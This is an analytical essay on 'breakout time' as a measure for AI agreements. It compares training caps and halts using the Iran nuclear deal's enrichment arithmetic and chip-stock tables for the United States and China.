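# Breakout time as a measure for comparing AI halts and training caps

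## What breakout time measures in an AI agreement

Breakout time is how long a state would need to build a dangerous AI model after deciding to break an agreement that forbids one, given the chips, models and knowledge it has when it decides. The term comes from nuclear arms control. Anyone negotiating limits on AI would have to consider breakout time, because it measures how soon cheating by the other side would matter.

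A "dangerous model" here means one with the level of capability that an agreement exists to prevent, and proposals differ on where that level is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop development before any system can automate AI research. The essay *AI breakout time* (September 2026) sets the level at systems that could take control from humans on their own or help individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks. These levels may not be equally far from today's models, so a breakout time of one year may be much more reassuring under one definition than under another.

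### Chips, training caps and halts

Developers train a large AI model by running a huge number of simple arithmetic operations over data and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights. Most of these operations can run side by side, which is why, according to the *Compute Forecast* supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, specialised AI chips do the work far more efficiently than ordinary processors. Frontier development takes thousands of these chips, and Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Most proposals for limiting AI start from hardware because inspectors can count chips and look for the buildings that house them, which they can't do with ideas.

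A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP by the figures Scher and colleagues use, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI computing. The speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second. Dividing a run's total FLOP by the combined speed of its chips gives the shortest time the run could take.

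Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, which means storing each number in 16 bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts at 8-bit precision, where the same chip is rated at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, about twice as many. Anyone converting chips into training time has to check which precision applies, because using the wrong one changes the answer by about a factor of two. Both ratings are peak figures, and real training runs fall short of them.

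Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. OpenAI was using around 1.7 million of them, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half of the chips then in operation. The rest served cloud customers, recommender systems and smaller AI companies, among other uses. A state that breaks out of an agreement may therefore be able to requisition many more chips than its leading laboratories have.

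A training cap limits the computation used to train a model, or the model's capability, and leaves chips available for other uses, mainly inference (running finished models). A halt is an agreement that stops frontier AI development as a whole, usually with controls on the chips themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training computation would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the amount developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

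A halt therefore has to restrict more than the size of training runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, inference and post-training (the additional training that follows a main run) as separate capacities that authorities may need. If someone has already trained a dangerous system, for instance, limiting new training runs does little, and authorities have to control inference. Caps and halts can overlap. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted also contains a FLOP limit, but combines it with chip monitoring and a ban on certain research.

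### The definition and its starting point

The fullest use of the term for AI is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an eventual halt. The agenda's glossary defines breakout time as the time a country would take "to develop dangerous AI capabilities or do certain AI activities", probably in violation of agreements or monitoring.

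The second half of that definition is broad enough to cover different questions in the agenda. Under the name "compute breakout time", Barnett and Scher ask how long China or North Korea would need to secretly produce an H100-class chip, given different realistic states of their supply chains. They ask separately how long a state would need to build covert data centres, given its existing data-centre capacity and any control mechanisms inside the chips. The agenda leaves these questions for others to research and gives no estimates.

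Both of these times end before a dangerous model exists. A state that has finished a hidden data centre still has to work out what to train and then train it. It seems best to treat chip production and construction as stages, and to keep the term "breakout time" for the whole path to a dangerous model, because a negotiator needs its full length to judge when cheating starts to matter.

Breakout time also depends on when the count starts. Elsewhere in the agenda, Barnett and Scher describe it as the time dangerous development takes to succeed "once efforts start in earnest". A government could first spend many months on preparations that look harmless, such as designing a data centre or recruiting researchers. An analyst who counts from the government's decision would include those months, while one who counts from the first forbidden training run would not, so the two could publish quite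 different breakout times even if they agreed on every fact.

### The parts of breakout time

The first part is getting chips ready. This may take very little time if the chips are already in working data centres. A state that has chips but nowhere to run them has to build a data centre first. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for one at gigawatt scale allows twelve months. Installation alone is quicker. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and use, and by the end of that year it spoke of weeks. These figures come from commercial projects that did not need to be kept secret, and a covert project would presumably take longer. A state without enough chips would have to smuggle or manufacture them first, which could well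 take longer than everything else combined.

Breakout time also includes research and experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final training run as the last step of a long and expensive exploration, in which companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, test ideas and train models that they never release. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes, from media reports, that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or inference. An estimate that covers only the final run will therefore be too short for a state that has to do this research itself. It may be about right for a state that has stolen a working recipe, or that completed its experiments while the agreement was still in force. Research time is arguably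 the hardest part of breakout time to estimate, because it depends on whether the dangerous model requires new ideas or only more computation than anyone has yet been allowed to use.

The length of the main training run is easier to estimate. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and gives economic reasons why runs longer than about nine months would be suboptimal. But a government in a breakout is not bound by commercial reasoning. With a small hidden cluster, it might accept a run of well over nine months. With a large stock of chips, it would probably use as many of them as possible at once to finish early.

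Further training, or post-training, comes last and turns the model from the main run into one that can carry out useful or dangerous tasks. It can take little time and compute. Barnett and Scher observe that rivals might find large training runs relatively easy to sabotage, but that early warning could be very difficult if a small amount of post-training on existing models were enough to cross the capability threshold. In that case a state would need no new data centre or main run, and its breakout time would be only the time that post-training takes.

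The sum of the four parts is an upper bound on breakout time, because a state can run experiments on the chips it has while builders work on the next site. The parts also get shorter as AI models become better at AI research. *AI breakout time* bases much of its argument on this effect. It argues that the step from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capability should take less time than the step from 60% to 80%, because the models available at 80% do more of the research.

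### The margin

Breakout time is of little use without two further quantities. One is detection time, from the decision to break the agreement until other states know about it with enough confidence to act. The other is response time, from that moment until their action takes effect. What is left over is the margin:

margin = breakout time − detection time − response time

A positive margin means that the response arrives before the dangerous model does. Barnett and Scher state the same requirement for a world where states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. These states must be able to detect and respond faster than any single country can break out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a similar condition in an economic model of a pause between a leading and a following country. The detection delay plus the time to act must be shorter than the time the follower needs to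 catch up with the paused leader. Gan therefore measures the time until the cheater catches up, which could happen before or after it has a dangerous model, depending on where the leader stopped.

Two agreements can rank differently by margin than by breakout time, as an invented example shows. Suppose one agreement removes most chips but provides for few inspections. Breakout would take 18 months, but other states would notice only after 14 and need 6 more to act. The margin is minus 2 months, so they would act too late. A second agreement leaves many more chips running, under constant inspection and with a response prepared in advance. Breakout would take only 9 months, but other states would notice after 1 month and act within 4 more. The margin is 4 months, so the second agreement is safer even though its breakout time is half as long.

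The second agreement is safer only as long as its inspections work. If the inspectors missed the violation for 6 months instead of 1, the margin would fall to minus 1 month. All three quantities are estimates, some of them poor, so a cautious negotiator would assume the shortest plausible breakout and the slowest plausible detection and response.

Detection involves more than noticing a warning sign. Gan cites a 1989 United States assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on strategic nuclear arms. It distinguished collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. For AI, the evaluation could take a while. A satellite image might show a new building with a large power supply, but a government would want to know what runs inside before confronting a rival.

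How states respond to a violation depends on what they want to achieve. They may try to stop the cheater's project by pressure, sabotage or force. Or they may restart their own development, which keeps the cheater from getting ahead but does nothing to prevent a dangerous model and may even bring one closer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares how quickly states could restart under different designs. If an agreement only verifies what states do, the other side can abandon it as soon as it detects a defection. If the chips enforce the rules, the other side must first disable the restrictions on its own chips, which gives a lead to a cheater who has secretly prepared a way around them. But if even a short violation would be decisive, enforced rules offer more protection, because they are harder to break and even an immediate restart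 would come too late.

### Open and secret breakout

In an open breakout, a state breaks the agreement using declared equipment, for instance by expelling inspectors from its data centres and starting a large training run. The other parties know at once, so detection time is close to zero. But the state can use every chip the agreement left it, so breakout time is as short as possible. The margin depends almost entirely on how fast the other parties act.

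In a secret breakout, the state uses hidden equipment or secretly uses declared equipment. It will usually have far fewer chips than in an open breakout and will need longer. Detection may also take longer or fail altogether, and if it fails, the state will have a dangerous model before any response begins. An agreement therefore has at least two breakout times and two margins, and anyone who publishes a single figure should say which one it is. A state could also combine the two methods by doing the research in secret and expelling the inspectors only when the main run is ready to start. The open phase would then be shorter than an estimate that assumes no preparation.

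### What an agreement can change

An agreement can reduce the number of chips a state holds, which slows its experiments and lengthens the main run. Barnett and Scher mention dismantling data centres, chips and chip factories as ways to extend breakout time.

An agreement can also change the models and methods a state would start from. Barnett and Scher warn that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited computing power, and states might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. They think the deletion would be difficult to verify because weights are files, which are easy to copy. More chips can partly make up for a weaker starting model, and vice versa. *AI breakout time* gives the example of a pause that permits a stronger model and a given number of chips, which may have about the same breakout time as one that permits a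 weaker model and twice as many chips. The same essay calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years.

Finally, an agreement can change how fast others notice a violation and act on it, through inspections, whistleblower protection or a response that governments have agreed on beforehand. These measures need not lengthen breakout time, but each month they cut from detection and response adds a month to the margin.

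## The Iran nuclear deal and its one-year standard

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is probably the best-known agreement negotiated with a target breakout time in mind. Iran concluded the deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, in Vienna with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its breakout time was a matter of weeks when the talks began, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The American negotiators had instructions to lengthen it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more.

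### What the negotiators measured

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Iran raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas, in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically contain uranium enriched to about 90%.

Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, explains that Iran's breakout time is the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, sets that amount at 25 kg of uranium-235, which is the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

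The count therefore ends before a bomb exists. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, surround it with explosives and fit the result to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that these steps would take several months or longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), US intelligence agencies in 2015 expected them to take about a year, but assumed that Iran could work on them while it enriched the uranium. On that assumption, Iran was about a year from having both the material and a bomb.

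### The limits and the official estimates

The one-year figure depended on limits on centrifuges, enrichment level and stockpile. For ten years, Iran could install no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment at its Natanz plant, all of them IR-1s, its oldest model. It could keep another 1,044 at a second plant, Fordow, but agreed not to enrich uranium there for fifteen years. During those fifteen years, it also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level. The deal also covered scrap, including powder enriched to 20% that was left in Iran's conversion process. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* explains that Iran had to ship this material out, dilute it or make it impossible to enrich further, so that it could not recover it later.

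These were large cuts. Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges before the deal, and the Washington Institute, a think tank, puts its earlier stock at 7,154 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% and 196 kg enriched to nearly 20%. The White House, in *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, gave a breakout time of two to three months before the deal and twelve months or more after it. US intelligence agencies still estimated breakout time at "about one year" in January 2019, according to the Arms Control Association (2021).

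The one-year standard was temporary. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a research group led by the former nuclear inspector David Albright, estimated that even if Iran complied fully, its breakout time would fall to four months by year 13 because the deal let it introduce better centrifuges. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumed that a breakout time of about four weeks or less would give Iran a nuclear weapons capability, and examined when Iran could reach that point without breaking the deal.

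### Working out the year

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The calculation gives each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the total value of what enters it:

SWU = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed)

The waste, or "tails", typically contains 0.3% to 0.4% uranium-235, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. With tails at 0.3%, a plant making 27.8 kg of 90% uranium uses 6,067 kg of natural uranium and leaves 6,039 kg of waste. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The work is therefore about 5,360 SWU.

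Iran's enrichment capacity depends on how well the IR-1 performs. The Washington Institute estimates that each machine delivers 1 SWU a year. If each delivers only 0.9, the 5,060 centrifuges supply about 4,550 SWU a year, and Iran would need 14 months to break out starting from natural uranium alone.

But Iran could also use its permitted stock of 300 kg of hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Producing that much 3.67% uranium takes about 940 SWU. Iran would already have done this work, so it would need only about 4,420 SWU more. The permitted centrifuges could supply that in 11.7 months, which is close to the official figure.

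The stock matters because most of the work of enrichment comes early. Making one kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 SWU from natural uranium, but only 69 from uranium at 3.67%. Enriching uranium to 3.67%, a level used in reactor fuel, is therefore 64% of the work of making it weapons-grade. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If no uranium-235 were lost, a plant would have to remove about 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.67%, and fewer than 200 more to reach 90%.

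A larger stock would have shortened breakout. With about 1,100 kg of 3.67% uranium hexafluoride, Iran could have made a bomb's worth of material in about five months without using any natural uranium. Defense One points out that negotiators could trade the limits against each other by allowing more material and fewer centrifuges. On these figures, 300 kg of stock is equivalent to about 1,050 extra centrifuges running for a year.

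The result also changes with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the others as in the first row.

| Case | Work still to do (SWU) | Supply per year (SWU) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kg stock, tails at 0.3%, 0.9 SWU per centrifuge | 4,420 | 4,550 | 11.7 months |
| No stock | 5,360 | 4,550 | 14.1 months |
| 1,100 kg stock | 1,920 | 4,550 | 5.1 months |
| Tails at 0.4% | 3,950 | 4,550 | 10.4 months |
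| 1.0 SWU per centrifuge | 4,420 | 5,060 | 10.5 months |
| 0.7 SWU per centrifuge | 4,420 | 3,540 | 15.0 months |

### From one year to less than a week

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. In July 2019 the IAEA began to find Iran exceeding the limits. By December 2020 the estimated breakout time had fallen to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the additional monitoring that the JCPOA required. A State Department official put the breakout time at "as little as one week" in March 2022. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was probably less than a week.

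Much of the change came from uranium enriched to 60%, which Iran started to accumulate in 2021. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, turning 60% uranium into material for five weapons takes 480 SWU, or 96 per weapon. Under the deal's limits, material for the first weapon would have taken about 4,420 SWU. The physicist Rob Goldston calculates that Iran had already done 99% of the work needed to enrich its entire 60% stock to 90%.

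*Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022), from Albright's institute, concluded that Iran had "effectively broken out slowly". A slow breakout is a problem for any agreement that relies on a margin, because the usual calculation assumes that the state decides to break out on a particular day and then races. Iran used up nearly all of its breakout time over about six years, in steps that inspectors could mostly see, and for most of that time no single step led to a response that stopped Iran.

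The lost time was also hard to recover. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials said that a return to the deal's limits would give a breakout time of less than a year because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. Iran's engineers would have kept that experience even if inspectors had removed the machines.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% that day, based on Iranian declarations and its own checks up to the day before (Associated Press, *Iran increased stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium before Israeli attack*, 2025). At 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, that is enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. In twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known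 to be operating (Murphy, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, 2026).

Estimates of the strikes' effect measure the time Iran would need to enrich the uranium and build a bomb, rather than breakout time. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that US intelligence agencies had estimated this time at three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year after them. A second US-Israeli campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, had not changed the estimate. American attacks had concentrated on conventional military targets, and Iran still had its uranium as far as anyone knew. Comparing these figures with the "less than one week" of May 2025 would wrongly suggest that breakout time had risen from days to a year.

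The strikes also weakened detection, the other side of the margin, because the IAEA lost access to the bombed sites. By June 2026 it had no information on the uranium and could not carry out its duties in Iran, the Associated Press reported in *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In November it still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began, or whether the plant held nuclear material, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Edwin Lyman, a physicist whom Axios interviewed for *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026), thinks the attacks could have made the threat greater than it would be if the IAEA still had full access.

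A rough calculation supports his concern. Goldston estimates that one group of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced model, can produce about 912 SWU a year. Such a group could do the 96 SWU needed for a first bomb in under six weeks if it started from 60% enriched uranium, but it would need nearly six years if it started from natural uranium. Missing a small plant for a while is therefore tolerable only if inspectors know where the enriched uranium is. Still, there is no public evidence that Iran is operating such a plant, and both American and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

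### Objections and replies

The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government had judged Iran more likely to use secret ones, so the estimate did not fully measure Iran's ability to make a bomb. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, reports the same judgement from US intelligence agencies and uses the common name for the secret route, "sneak-out".

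Defenders reply that the limits on declared plants were only part of the deal. Inspectors would monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and key centrifuge parts for 20, so a secret plant would need its own hidden supply of both. Defense One argues that Iran would take much longer if it used only secret sites. This seems right for the years when the deal was in force, but the argument is much weaker now that Iran has a stock of 60% uranium that nobody can account for. JINSA, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, argued in 2015 that the less an agreement rolled back Iran's programme, the stricter its means of detection would have to be. That follows from the arithmetic of the margin, and both supporters and opponents of the deal could accept it.

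Critics also object that the measure leaves out the time needed to build the weapon. Defenders usually answer that producing the material is the hardest part and takes the most resources. The later steps are also easier to hide, as the Arms Control Association admits, and estimates of how long they would take are less certain. US officials estimated about a year in 2022, but General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US military officer, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need "several months" and did not explain his assumptions. Negotiators could at least set a limit on centrifuges that inspectors could check.

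The assumption that a state would seek only one bomb is also questionable. The Arms Control Association considers it very unlikely that Iran would abandon its treaty obligations for one untested weapon. A larger arsenal would take more material and time, so the one-bomb figure is too short for a state that wants several weapons.

Another problem is that breakout time does not measure whether a state wants a weapon. In 2025 Iran could probably have made the material for one in less than a week, yet US intelligence agencies stated that it was not building one, and the IAEA had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. Some states may stop close to the threshold on purpose. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, calls Iran's policy of "nuclear threshold status" a folly in view of the war. A short breakout time may therefore give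 a rival a reason to attack before the state has decided to break out. Negotiators could answer that intentions are hard to verify and can change faster than a country can install thousands of centrifuges.

Finally, the figures look more exact than they are. Iran Watch describes its estimates as theoretical minimums and expects the real times to be longer. Different assumptions about weapon design can also shorten the time. The Washington Institute cites an American estimate that a basic weapon needs at least 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, though advanced designs may need only 15 kg. If the goal were 15 kg of 90% uranium, breakout under the deal's limits would take about five months instead of nearly twelve. Lyman says that 60% uranium could already make weapons with "a huge bang", so even the 90% level is partly a convention.

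Official estimates have also changed in ways that are hard to follow. The Heritage Foundation complained in *Is the Obama Administration Misleading Americans* that the administration's estimate of Iran's existing breakout time went from over a year in October 2013 to two or three months in 2015. The earlier figure may have been for a finished weapon, but people who heard both figures could hardly have known that.

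A State Department official defended the measure more modestly, telling the Congressional Research Service that it was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks. It worked reasonably well for that purpose because if the IR-1 performs worse than expected, breakout time rises by the same proportion under every package of limits built on it, and the packages keep the same order. The measure is much less reliable as a forecast of how many months the world would have to respond.

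### What carries over to AI

Some advocates of an AI pause want to copy the Iranian standard with a longer target, and there are good reasons to try. Enriched uranium and advanced chips both take rare equipment to produce, and inspectors can count them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories need, while centrifuge parts have suppliers in several countries. Both also have civilian uses. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the same chips can run finished models or train new ones.

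The trade-off between centrifuges and stock also has a fairly close counterpart in AI, where the chips a state may use resemble the centrifuges and the models it already has resemble the stock of partly enriched uranium. An agreement that counted chips and ignored existing models would have the same flaw as one that limited centrifuges but not the stock. The experience Iran gained after 2018 also has a counterpart, since researchers who discover a more efficient training method will still know it after inspectors remove their chips.

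The largest difference is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 is a rough figure, but physicists understand why it is roughly right, and the United States and Iran get the same answer from the formula for separative work. No comparable formula exists for AI. The computation required also falls as methods improve, whereas the separative work for a kilogram of 90% uranium has not changed in decades. Nor does anyone know whether today's models represent 30% or 90% of the work towards a dangerous one. An AI breakout estimate could therefore be wrong by much more than the few months that separate most rows of the table above.

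Strong AI models speed up later AI research, by an amount developers can only estimate. The last part of uranium enrichment is also quick, but engineers can calculate its speed in advance, and a stock of uranium does not help its owner build better centrifuges.

The final steps also differ. Iran would have needed months to turn uranium into a weapon, and one untested bomb might not have been much use to it. Post-training an AI model may take much less time, and a state with one dangerous model can copy it onto all the chips it has, so the objection that nobody would break out for a single weapon is much weaker for AI.

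The JCPOA also restricted a single state that had no bomb, and five of the six countries negotiating with it had nuclear weapons of their own. The states that matter most in an AI agreement already have large stocks of chips and models close to the frontier. The United States and China would each have to accept limits and inspect the other, so negotiators would need to work out a breakout time for both. Iran gave up about two thirds of its centrifuges and, by the White House's figure, 98% of its uranium. Cuts that deep in an AI agreement would restrict much of the commercial use of AI. And if the United States or China cheated, the other could not bomb its data centres, as Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow, without risking a nuclear war.

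## A training cap that leaves the chips running

The simplest AI agreement would limit the size of training runs and nothing else. Suppose the United States and China banned any run above 10^26 FLOP. A run like Grok 4's, about five times that size, would be illegal, but data centres could keep serving customers and companies could buy as many chips as they liked. The equivalent for Iran would have been a limit on the enrichment level with no limit on centrifuges.

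Under a training cap, a model counts as dangerous if its training takes more than some number of FLOP. Nobody knows the right number, so the best an analyst can do is calculate breakout time for a range of thresholds and see how much the result depends on the choice.

### Chips that serve customers

A state that broke the cap would have to take chips away from customers, because the chips that a cap leaves running are already in use. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI, the price of an hour on a chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

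Switching chips from inference to training is technically quite easy, because the same chips can do both. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Companies can also transfer the use of whole data centres. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its Colossus 1 site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor. Even the chips used to select Instagram posts run large transformers, the same type of model that underlies chatbots.

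To divert a data centre, a government would order its owner to stop serving customers, load the training software and data, and use the machines for a single training run. The owner would lose revenue, and the public would lose services that many people use daily (OpenAI alone has around a billion users). A government in an open breakout might well accept that. In a secret breakout, it would more likely take a small share of the chips, and customers who noticed slower service could blame the general chip shortage.

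### How long the main run takes

The length of the main run follows from a simple formula:

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes 40%, a reasonable figure for a large run.

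One H100-equivalent at 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5×10^19 a day. A cluster of 100,000 performs about 3.5×10^24 a day, so it would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP and about 290 days to complete one of 10^27.

| H100-equivalents | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years | 7,900 years |
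| 10,000 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1 million | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10 million | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were already running, assuming installation takes three months. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the 20 million, or about 14 million. That 14 million is the best available guide to the stock in the United States, but it leaves out smaller American owners and includes data centres that the five companies have built abroad.

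*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a figure of 1.12 million for China, taken from Epoch AI's data. The true number is probably higher, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese estimates. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

The next table applies the formula to these stocks. Its rows overlap because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. All figures are for the end of 2025 except the one for the largest known data centre, which is from 2026.

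| Stock | H100-equivalents | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, including chips not yet installed | 20.2 million | 1.4 days | 14 days | 143 days |
| Five largest American owners | 14.3 million | 2 days | 20 days | 202 days |
| Google | 5 million | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 13 days | 126 days | 3.4 years |
| OpenAI (chips used) | 1.74 million | 17 days | 166 days | 4.5 years |
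| Anthropic (chips used) | 1.19 million | 24 days | 243 days | 6.7 years |
| China | 1.12 million | 26 days | 258 days | 7.1 years |
| Largest known data centre | 0.7 million | 41 days | 1.1 years | 11 years |

These times are probably too long for late 2026. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is nearly twice China's entire estimated stock at the end of 2025. A plain cap would let this growth continue.

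The five American companies have nearly thirteen times as many chips as China, so a main run of any size would take China about thirteen times as long. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably object that the same cap on training gives the United States a much shorter breakout time. An American negotiator might answer that the chips belong to private companies, and that the government would first have to make them comply.

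Secret diversion is feasible for the larger stock, which belongs to the five companies. Five per cent of it is about 715,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 40 days. Five per cent of China's stock would take 17 months to do the same run.

### Why a lower cap changes little

In the formula, breakout time depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs and how many chips the state can use, but not on the cap the state was previously supposed to observe.

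A lower cap can lengthen breakout time if the state starts from a model that it trained legally. Suppose a state has one million H100-equivalents, and the dangerous model needs 10^28 FLOP. Suppose also that all the computation spent on the permitted model counts towards the dangerous one, which favours the cheating state. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of the work is already done and the rest takes 260 days. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, nearly all the work remains and takes 289 days. Lowering the cap by a factor of 100 therefore adds less than a month, while halving the number of chips would add more than eight months.

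Iran's limit on the enrichment level did more to lengthen breakout time, because most of the work of enrichment comes early. A training cap would have a similar effect only if it were close to the dangerous level. With a cap of 8×10^27 in the same example, the state could finish in 58 days, so lowering the cap to 10^27 would add about 200 days. But since nobody knows where the dangerous level is, negotiators can't tell whether a cap is close to it.

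A lower cap would also lengthen breakout time in ways that this arithmetic does not include. Weaker permitted models would help less with AI research, and engineers would have no experience of very large runs. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for frontier training, though this effect depends on the size of the chip stock, which negotiators could limit directly.

The formula can also give the number of chips a state could keep if the main run had to take a year, the target for Iran. That number is about 79,000 H100-equivalents for a run of 10^27 FLOP and 790,000 for a run of 10^28. To meet the 79,000 limit, China would have to give up about 93% of its estimated stock, and the five American companies more than 99% of theirs.

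### What the formula leaves out

A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the United States longer than the two days given by the formula, which assumes that every chip can work on the same run. The chips are spread across many data centres, and a training run needs fast connections between them. The largest known site has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of what the five American companies own, and a run on that site alone would take 41 days. Training across several sites would be faster if engineers could make it work at this scale, but the companies own several types of chip, and combining them in one run would presumably be difficult. Chips that cannot join the main run can still do experiments or generate training data, so networking lengthens breakout time by less than it seems to.

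Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so an agreement that ignored the size of individual sites would gradually lose whatever protection networking provides.

Failed runs also make breakout longer. Berg and Ho point out that a large increase in scale usually requires experiments and "derisking runs", which take time however many chips are available. They suggest this may partly explain why OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A state that has observed a cap for years would face a worse version of this problem, because it would be jumping from small runs to a very large one.

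Experiments could add more time than failed runs, depending on when the state does them. Suppose a dangerous model needs a final run of 10^27 FLOP and experiments that use three times as much. China's stock of chips would take 103 days to do both. But each experiment could be far below the cap, and therefore legal. If Chinese researchers had finished the experiments before the decision to break out, only the 26-day final run would remain. A company can also use its chips to generate synthetic training data before a breakout without breaking a rule on the size of runs.

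Post-training adds time after a new main run, but if post-training alone is enough to make a permitted model dangerous, no new main run is needed. A cap could count post-training computation towards the limit, but developers might dispute which computation belongs to a model's total and which is separate research.

Some omissions clearly make breakout shorter. A developer who trains at 8-bit precision can reach up to twice the speed in the tables. Berg and Ho assume 8-bit training for a hypothetical US national project with 27 million H100-equivalents, and conclude that it could carry out a 100-day run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. At 16-bit precision, the same chips would manage about half of that in the same time. Better training methods would also reduce the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model.

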